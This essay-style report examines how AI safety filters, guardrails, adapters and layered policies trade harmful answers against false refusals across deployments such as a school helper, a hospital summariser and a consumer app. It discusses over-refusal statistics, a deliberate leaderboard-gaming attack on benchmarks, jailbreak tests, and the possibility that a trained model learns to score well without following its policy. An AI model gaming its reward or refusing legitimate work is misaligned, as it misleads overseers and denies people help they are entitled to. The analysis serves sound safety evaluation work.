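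Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four public benchmarks. They took two language models and generated thousands of random rules for deciding which of the two should answer each question. They submitted every rule, kept those that received favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote. The combined system had no real new ability, but it was built from rules that had done well largely by chance. They then checked whether it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones.

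| Benchmark | False winners, one total score | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

In the last column, the attackers saw a submission's per-task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The combined system never came first on the fresh questions.

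This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same trouble. Developers do have a reason to try many versions, though. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with more models on LMArena, and more votes on them, tended to have higher top scores. (Better companies may simply release more models.)

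The benchmark's owner can reduce this risk by limiting which weights people may request, but some users will then not get the comparison they need. The owner can also hold back a second set of questions and use it only to confirm a winner. A hospital that applies its own weights to its own private test faces much less of this risk, provided it doesn't send the results to suppliers who then tune their products to them.

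### Worst-group rules, minimums and profiles

A worst-group rule ranks models by the result for the group or use they serve worst. This keeps bad results visible, as does NIST's CoRIx, which takes the highest of three risk scores, but both methods exaggerate results that are partly bad luck. If a homework helper's true success rate were 85% in all 60 combinations of use, language and user group, and teachers rated 50 replies in each, the lowest observed rate would average about 72%. A rival tested in only ten combinations would look safer because it had fewer chances of an unlucky result.

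Setting a minimum score for each use tests whether the model is good enough for that use. The minimums can differ, because a homework explanation and a radiology summary don't need the same reliability. Adding the shortfalls into one score hides whether the model meets each minimum. Rofin and colleagues include a measure of how far a system falls short of 0.95, the same figure for every task. Every score for X and Y is below 0.95, so both would fall short by an average of 0.15 across the three uses and tie, as they do under equal weights. The minimums therefore have to remain separate pass-or-fail conditions.

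Small samples can also put a score below a minimum by chance. In the example with 60 combinations, about seven would fall below a minimum of 80% this way, so a team should set minimums only where failure would be serious.

The remaining option is to publish all the results with no total. This keeps disagreements between results visible and lets a hospital go straight to the column it needs. *HUMAINE*, a paper from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, describes a leaderboard along these lines, with several columns, uncertainty ranges for each model's rank, and results reweighted to match a target population. However, buyers must still decide how much weight to give each column. A busy buyer with 24 columns to compare may well average them, which gives them equal weight without anyone having justified it.

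These options work better together. A customer can first discard every model that falls below the minimum for any use the customer needs, then apply its own weights to the rest. If the minimum is 0.70 for each of the three uses and the customer needs all three, only Y remains. If the customer doesn't screen job applicants, both models pass, and X is better in the other two uses.

### From a ranking to a release

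A ranking always puts some model first, even if every model on it is dangerous. A release decision must allow for releasing none of them, and for deciding differently in different deployments. Part of the difficulty in choosing one best model comes from assuming that everyone must have the same one. Suppose the minimum scores are 0.75 for homework, 0.85 for summaries and 0.75 for screening, and that X passes only for homework and summaries, and Y only for homework and screening. The developer could offer X to the school and the hospital, and Y to the recruiter. If it can afford to maintain only X, it can refuse to supply X for screening.

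Minimums matter most when a change helps one group and harms another. Suppose 80% of the homework helper's pupils use English and 20% use Bengali, and it answers 90% of the English questions well and 82% of the Bengali ones. An update raises the English rate to 94% and lowers the Bengali rate to 74%. The average rises from 88.4% to 90%, so a team that looks only at that figure would release the update. A minimum of 80% for each language would block the release, however large the gain in English.

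With a minimum of 70%, the update would pass, and Bengali-speaking pupils would lose eight points so that others could gain four. A minimum prevents such trades only when they would take a group below it. A team that wants to limit losses above the minimum needs a second rule, for example that no group may lose more than two points. If the team tested the old and new versions on separate samples of 384 Bengali questions, the margin of error on the difference would be more than five points, which is too large to check a two-point limit. The team would need many more questions, or would have to give both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one.

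A minimum can also keep a bad system in place. If the helper answers 60% of Bengali questions well and an update would raise this to 75%, a rule that blocks anything below 80% would leave pupils with the worse version. For an update, the team should compare the new version with the one people already have, and consider separately whether either should be available in Bengali. For a new product, a sensible starting minimum is how well people do without it. The hospital, for instance, could require that doctors who use the summaries miss no more urgent follow-ups than doctors who read the full reports.

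The team also has to decide whether the hospital or the supplier bears the risk of sampling error. If the minimum for summaries is 85% and the rule looks only at the measured rate, a summariser whose true rate is 83% can pass with a lucky sample. Its supplier benefits from a small test, because results vary more in small samples. The hospital can instead require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 85%. The summariser would then need to score about 91% on 100 reports but only about 88% on 384, which gives a supplier with a good product a reason to test on more reports.

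## Reducing harm separately in each deployment

When a deployment falls below its minimum, the developer or the customer can often fix the problem without shutting the deployment down. But the fix can cause problems in other deployments. For example, retraining the model to avoid giving sedative doses can also remove them from the hospital's summaries. Even within one deployment, a filter that blocks harmful answers nearly always blocks some legitimate ones too, so the team needs to know how many false refusals it accepts for each harmful answer it prevents.

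### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose a supplier offers a stricter version of its safety filter. With the old version, a model answers 4% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of legitimate ones. With the new version, it answers 1% and refuses 12%. Two customers are considering the new version. One runs a consumer chat app, where 0.5% of requests are harmful, and the other runs a reference tool for clinicians, where 0.05% are.

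| Per 100,000 requests | Consumer app | Clinicians' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 50 |
| Harmful answers, old and new filter | 20 and 5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| False refusals, old and new filter | 2,985 and 11,940 | 2,999 and 11,994 |
| Extra false refusals per harmful answer prevented | about 600 | about 6,000 |

The filter's error rates are the same in both places, but harmful requests are ten times rarer in the clinicians' tool. If *q* is the share of requests that are harmful, then

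extra refusals per harmful answer prevented = [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × (rise in false refusal rate)/(fall in harmful answer rate)

The rise divided by the fall is 0.09/0.03 = 3 for both customers, while (1 − *q*)/*q* is 199 for the app and 1,999 for the tool.

The app should therefore buy the filter only if one harmful answer is at least as bad as 600 false refusals. That is plausible if the harmful answers help people plan violence and a false refusal only makes someone reword a question about kitchen knives. For the clinicians, the figure is 6,000, and each false refusal does more harm, because a doctor who can't look up a drug's maximum dose may have a patient waiting. The stricter filter would probably make their tool worse.

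The app can prevent nearly as many harmful answers with far fewer false refusals by using the stricter filter only where harmful requests are concentrated. Suppose a quick topic check picks out 5,000 of the 100,000 requests, including 450 of the 500 harmful ones. If the filter's error rates stay the same on these requests, it prevents 13.5 harmful answers instead of 15 and adds about 410 false refusals instead of 8,955. That is 30 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented. The real figure would be higher, since a strict filter is most likely to refuse legitimate questions about subjects like drugs or weapons, but it would have to be 20 times higher to cancel the advantage over filtering every request.

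Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend a similar adjustment for published test results, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the model would answer about six hateful requests for every one about self-harm. The calculation leaves out severity, so it doesn't show that hateful answers are the bigger problem. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% reported only or mainly pass-or-fail rates.

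### Limits on use and human review

A deployer can reduce harm without changing the software. The school can withhold essay feedback from younger pupils, and the hospital can require doctors to open the full report before acting on a summary. Anybody who controls the workflow can make such a rule within a day, and the rule can't affect another customer's product.

Safeguards in each deployment make the model less useful and take up staff time. If 1% of 100,000 requests go to a reviewer who spends two minutes on each, the reviews take about 33 hours. Review also fails, without anyone noticing, when people approve things out of habit, as the northern screeners did in the rail company example. A ban can fail because staff switch to a chatbot that nobody has tested.

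Limits matter more when a system can act by itself. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across a user's apps. Users set what an agent may do on its own, partly through custom rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts.

### A threshold for each deployment

The application builder can often set a filter's threshold to suit the harm that errors would cause in that deployment, as the crisis line and the school needed to. Changing the threshold takes minutes and costs almost nothing.

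Changing a filter's threshold can only trade false positives for false negatives, or the reverse. If the filter gives the same score to a nurse asking about a lethal dose and to someone planning to take one, no threshold will separate them.

The same filter score can also correspond to different levels of risk in different deployments. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the probability a filter gives that responses are unsafe and how often they are unsafe. Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, had an error of 0.051 on a general safety test and 0.169 on CoSApien, a test in which each of five imagined organisations has its own policy. A builder who copies a threshold from the filter's documentation may therefore get a very different balance of false alarms and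 missed harms, and should set the threshold using a few hundred labelled messages from the deployment.

### Written policies that a guardrail reads

Some newer guardrails take the deployment's own policy as input with each conversation, rather than using a fixed list of forbidden topics, and flag which rules the conversation breaks. The builder or the deployer can change the policy by editing a document. However, running a second model on every message adds delay and expense.

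This only helps if the guardrail applies the policy it reads, but several LLM judges barely changed their verdicts when researchers redefined "safe". *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails can follow policies they haven't seen before. Language models wrote 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity, and three policies for each conversation, with 61,699 distinct rules in total. The guardrails had to list every rule that the conversation broke.

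The easiest policies have about 16 rules that a guardrail can check separately. For instance, if a chatbot advises on using a named person's social media posts, one rule requires it to say that it isn't giving legal advice. Other rules are distractors that are on topic but irrelevant to what the chatbot did. The middle level adds exceptions that can cancel a rule and conditions that can make one stricter, bringing the total to about 29 rules. At the hardest level, the researchers rewrote the policy in the vocabulary of a fictional framework, so a guardrail had to learn new concepts from the policy itself.

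The table gives the share of cases in which a guardrail's list exactly matched the answer key. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is an open model made for applying custom policies.

| Guardrail and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
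| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These numbers make guardrails look worse than they would be in most products. A filter usually has to decide only whether to block a message, and it can get that right while missing one of six broken rules. Of the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed about only 10% at the easiest level and 15% at the middle one. The answer key may also contain mistakes, since it comes from votes among language models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of it, but if the key were wrong about even one rule in 50, a perfect guardrail would match it exactly on only about 72% of the easiest policies. Few schools write their rules in an invented vocabulary, so the middle column is probably the most relevant to them. Newer models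 are already available and may do better.

In other ways, the test is too lenient. GPT-5.5 refused to assess 7.9% of the cases, and the scores exclude these, but a real product has to handle messages that its guardrail won't assess. The conversations also broke five to seven rules on average, so the results are weak evidence of how often a guardrail would block a conversation that breaks none.

Models often made errors by matching a keyword without checking the context, for example by treating a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it endorsed. When a policy had exceptions, they tended to rely on one phrase that seemed to trigger an exception and miss other facts that ruled it out. A deployer should therefore write policies with few exceptions and test each exception with cases that fall just inside and just outside it.

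Asking about one rule at a time raised the specialised guardrail's score from 2.0% to 42.3% at the middle level. But that method requires about 29 checks per conversation instead of one, and a deployer would have to arrange the relevant parts of the policy for each check, as Zhang and colleagues did. An alternative is to let a strong model check its own work step by step. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 33.3% to 41.1% at the middle level when it ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work as an agent.

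Deleting a rule may not make a guardrail permissive. Jiang and colleagues built a guardrail model that takes written rules as input, and it labelled 84.3% of responses in a forbidden category as unsafe. When they removed the category from the policy, the share was still about 72%. When they replaced the rule with explicit permission, it fell to about 14%, and labels in other categories hardly changed. A hospital that wants its summaries to mention sedative doses should explicitly permit this in the policy, because removing a ban on discussing drugs might achieve very little.

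### Small modules added to a model

A separate guardrail has to process the whole conversation again after the main model. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapter, a small network that avoids most of this repeated work by reading the main model's internal calculations as they happen. The adapter doesn't change the main model.

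An adapter can classify a request as safe or unsafe, or it can alter the answer. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score, and the safety adapter produces its own set of scores. The system combines them:

final scores = λ × main model's scores + (1 − λ) × adapter's scores

With λ at 1, the adapter has no influence. As λ falls towards 0, the answer becomes more cautious. A developer could run one model for everybody and choose λ separately for the school and the hospital. Krishna and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and they found that the quality of one adapter's answers dropped quickly once λ went below 0.4.

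Using two adapters gave better results, with one switching the other on only when a request looked unsafe. The test used Zephyr-7B, a small model without explicit safety training.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Chat quality (higher is better) | Harmfulness score (lower is better) | Safe responses to jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.07 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.37 | 0.04 | 66% |
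| Small adapter, switched on when needed | 6.89 | 0.04 | 74% |
| Larger adapter, switched on when needed | 7.07 | 0.11 | 55% |

The small adapter made the model as safe as ordinary training did on one test and safer on the other, and it preserved more of the model's chat quality. It added less than 2% to the computation required, and the larger adapter, which copies the model's last two layers, added less than 8%. A separate guardrail the size of the main model roughly doubles the computation.

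Installing an adapter requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer or a customer running a model with published weights can do it. A hospital that uses the model through the developer's servers would have to ask the developer to install one.

The weak point is the classifier that switches the adapter on. If it misses an unsafe request, the adapter stays off and the model answers as if it had no safety training, and Zephyr has none apart from the adapter. Krishna and colleagues suggest increasing the adapter's influence with the estimated risk instead of switching it on all at once. A developer could also leave basic safety training in the main model. The chat quality test covers conversation and following instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the adapter would make the model refuse a toxicologist's legitimate question.

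### Training for a particular set of rules

Developers often train a language model to give answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. An ordinary reward model applies one built-in standard of safety. Jiang and colleagues' Configurable Safety Reward Model also takes a written set of rules as input, and it scores the same answer differently under different rules.

The researchers trained the reward model on real conversations but changed the rules that applied to them. For example, a language model would invent a category that prohibited a previously acceptable response, and the response's label would change from safe to unsafe. The researchers also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule so that the reward model would learn how serious a violation was.

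On CoSApien's custom policies, it scored an F1 of 0.946, compared with 0.869 for the best existing filter they tested. Without the invented categories in its training, it scored only 0.815. The gain was much smaller on DynaBench, a test with long and often unusual policies, where it scored 0.758 and the general model it started from scored 0.734. (CoSApien has only 200 prompts, and F1 is a poor guide to the cost of errors anyway.)

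Jiang and colleagues then used the configurable reward model to train versions of a small Mistral model for five imagined organisations, including a game developer and a language-learning company. They compared these with versions trained using safety scores from Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model. With their main online training method, the configurable reward model produced a more helpful but less safe model for all five organisations. For the language-learning company, helpfulness was 4.71 instead of 3.04, and the safety score was 0.825 instead of 0.931. With another method, the two sets of models were about equally safe, and those trained with the configurable reward model were slightly more helpful in four of the five cases.

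The paper describes the outcome as a better balance because its combined score multiplies safety by helpfulness. A school might reasonably prefer the safer version. It should see both scores and decide how much weight to give each, since multiplying them sets a trade-off that nobody at the school chose.

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can use this method, but each set of rules requires its own training run and adds another version to store, test and update. The trained model may also learn to get high scores without following the policy. Jiang and colleagues say they haven't studied this problem systematically.

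Training can reduce both kinds of error, which a threshold can't do. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first added one sentence to the instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, telling it not to answer questions that violate regulations. Its average safety on five tests rose from 68.9% to 84.2%, but false refusals rose from 5.1% to 12.7% on five tests of harmless questions, many of which look dangerous. The researchers then trained the model to consult a document of 107 safety rules only when it judged that it needed to, which raised safety to 99.0% and cut false refusals to 4.3%.

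The fall in false refusals is less reliable than it looks. The overall rate fell only because of OR-Bench, where refusals dropped from 15.1% to 5.2%, and the researchers had taken training questions from the OR-Bench collection. On the other four tests, the trained model refused more harmless questions than the original did, 4.1% on average instead of 2.6%. The researchers also used the same safety model to reward answers in training and to grade the tests. Even so, cutting unsafe answers from 31% to 1% while raising false refusals by 1.5 points would be a far better tradeoff than the one-line instruction achieves.

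### A fixed core beneath adjustable rules

If customers can change all the rules, some will remove ones that protect people. A layered system prevents this by fixing a core of rules and letting customers change the rest. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called PACT to work this way. It first checks a request against the core, which covers dangers such as the sexual exploitation of children, biological weapons and financial fraud. If the request matches, the model declines or redirects the user without considering the customer's rules. Otherwise it reads those rules, which specify whether to comply, redirect or refuse for each kind of request.

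PACT performed well when the customer's rules said to comply with a request. On five kinds of requests that were new to it, it scored 0.885 on a scale from −1 to 1 that combines safety and helpfulness, while the best of the four alternatives scored 0.541. But when the rules said to redirect the user, PACT scored 0.228, the lowest of the five methods. Its average across the two cases fell from 0.557 to 0.234 without the step of naming the risk and then choosing the action.

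Customers can't edit the core policy, but the model can still give unsafe responses. With the core policy alone, 95.9% of PACT's responses were safe on average across public tests, but only 87.6% were safe on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests. Making the model refuse outright instead of redirecting users raised the average to 98.4% but made the answers less helpful. Regulators who are told that a model has an unbreakable core should ask for figures like these.

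Si and colleagues mention other drawbacks. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, which takes more computing power, and one wrong label at the start leads to the wrong action at the end. It is often unclear whether a request belongs to the core or to the customer's rules. Retraining the core takes a developer, but a customer can write its own layer in ordinary language.

OpenAI uses a similar structure for its commercial models. In October 2026, it announced a new version of its public description of intended model behaviour in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two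 versions and found the red lines unchanged. Rules at the top, or "root", level can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can be enough to override guidelines, the weakest defaults.

The boundary between the layers can change. The October version moved the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters to deployers because the guardrails in SafePyramid went wrong on exceptions and borderline cases. A school still has to test the model's behavior, because the Spec only describes what OpenAI intends.

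### Protecting one group of people

Cerebral's crisis filter is a documented protection for one group, patients who may be about to harm themselves or others. About 54 of every 1,000 messages it received in use were real crises. Its estimated error rates imply that it would correctly flag about 53 of these and falsely flag about 28 other messages. Specialists would therefore find a real crisis in roughly two-thirds of the flagged messages, a good rate for a task where a miss can be fatal.

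The filter screens messages, so nobody has to decide in advance which patients are vulnerable. Protecting minors is harder because the system usually has to identify them. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, 10% of them under 18, and its age check correctly flags 90% of minors but also flags 5% of adults. It would apply the children's rules to 9,000 minors and 4,500 adults, and miss 1,000 minors. In an app where only 1% of users are minors, the same check would restrict 900 minors and 4,950 adults. Adults who want the restriction lifted would have to prove their age, perhaps by uploading an identity document.

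PACT's core includes a category for harm to minors, but Si and colleagues don't report that category's error rates separately, so their results don't show how well PACT protects children. A team should also check that children still get help instead of refusals.

### Testing every deployment before and after

A team should test a change in every deployment it reaches, including those it wasn't meant to fix. The invented results below show what might happen if the developer retrained its model to stop giving pupils advice on sedatives.

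| Deployment | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Legitimate requests refused, before and after | Other failure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper (the target) | 4% and 1% | 3% and 4% | Evasive answers in biology: 2% and 3% |
| Radiology summariser | None in the test | 0.2% and 0.3% | Sedative dose missing from summary: 1% and 9% |
| Hiring assistant | 1% and 1% | 1% and 1% | Pharmacists' experience left out: 0% and 4% |

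A developer that tested only the homework helper would release this version. A developer that also counted refusals in every deployment would release it too, because the summariser rarely refuses and instead leaves out the dose. The people who know each deployment therefore have to identify less obvious failures like this beforehand, which they can do while writing down what the deployment permits and forbids.

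Each deployment needs a set of harmful requests and a set of legitimate ones. The team can draw most of the legitimate requests at random from real use, then add some that look dangerous but aren't and report the results for those separately. Random sampling won't find enough harmful requests. In the clinicians' tool, even 100,000 real requests contain only about 50, so the team has to collect or write them, and then use the real base rate to calculate how often harm would occur. If a model answers none of 300 harmful requests, the team can be about 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 1% of requests of that kind.

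The old and new versions should answer the same requests. Suppose the old version refuses 30 of 1,000 legitimate requests and the new one refuses 60. If *b* requests are newly refused, *c* are newly answered and *n* is the total, the margin of error on the change is

margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 35 and *c* = 5, the rise is 3 points with a margin of error of 1.2 points, whereas two separate samples of 1,000 would give a margin of 1.8. Experts also need to read only the 40 requests where the versions differ to see whether the new refusals are mistakes.

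Before running the tests, the team should set the largest acceptable rise in each type of failure, including false refusals, for each deployment and for groups such as younger pupils or Bengali speakers. If the change exceeds a limit for a deployment or group it wasn't meant to help, the developer can apply the fix more narrowly, in this case by leaving the main model unchanged and giving the school a guardrail or an adapter. It should then release the change to a small share of users and keep the old version ready to restore.

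### Should safety rules be local?

On these numbers, separate rules for each deployment work better than a single filter. A filter strict enough for the consumer app would wrongly refuse clinicians about 6,000 times for each harmful answer prevented, and one relaxed enough for clinicians would give the app's users less protection than they need. Risk also differs between users, so the same rules would protect some of them less than others.

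However, people who use several products may find local rules inconsistent. The girl recovering from anorexia might get a careful reply from the homework helper in the afternoon and a diet plan from a consumer app in the evening. The school's rule still protects her while she uses the helper. But someone looking for instructions to make a nerve agent needs only one product to provide them, so strict rules in the other products offer little protection. This seems the best reason for a fixed core, and it suggests that the core should cover severe harms that a determined person could get help with from whichever product has the weakest rules. Local rules are better suited to harms that depend mainly on who is asking.

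Rules for particular groups can also encourage profiling. To treat a user as a minor, or as someone with an eating disorder, a system has to ask, look it up or guess. If it guesses wrong, it may deny an adult an answer. Even a correct guess may create a record of an illness the user never meant to disclose. OpenAI's October Spec includes guidance on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. According to Mowshowitz, it tells the model not to overgeneralise from them or reveal private information. Attaching the rule to the message or the deployment is safer where it works. For example, a hospital login shows that the user is probably a clinician without requiring any inference about their health.

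The worry that deployers will be lax is the hardest to answer. Si and colleagues acknowledge that customers could use PACT's permissive setting to get around safeguards, and they want organisations to audit custom policies, particularly in health care and education. Even well-meaning deployers have a commercial reason to loosen their rules. With the stricter filter, the consumer app's staff would face thousands of annoyed users for every few harmful answers prevented, and users wouldn't notice the harmful answers they had been spared. Complaints would push staff towards the old filter whether or not it was the better choice.

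Developers can counter this by making defaults harder to loosen than to tighten. A customer could tighten its rules freely as long as it checked for false refusals. To loosen a default, it would have to show the developer both error rates before and after the change, measured on its own requests, and accept that the developer may withdraw permission. The clinicians' tool could probably meet that standard fairly easily. Small customers might find the testing expensive, so developers would need to offer shared test sets for common settings such as schools and clinics.
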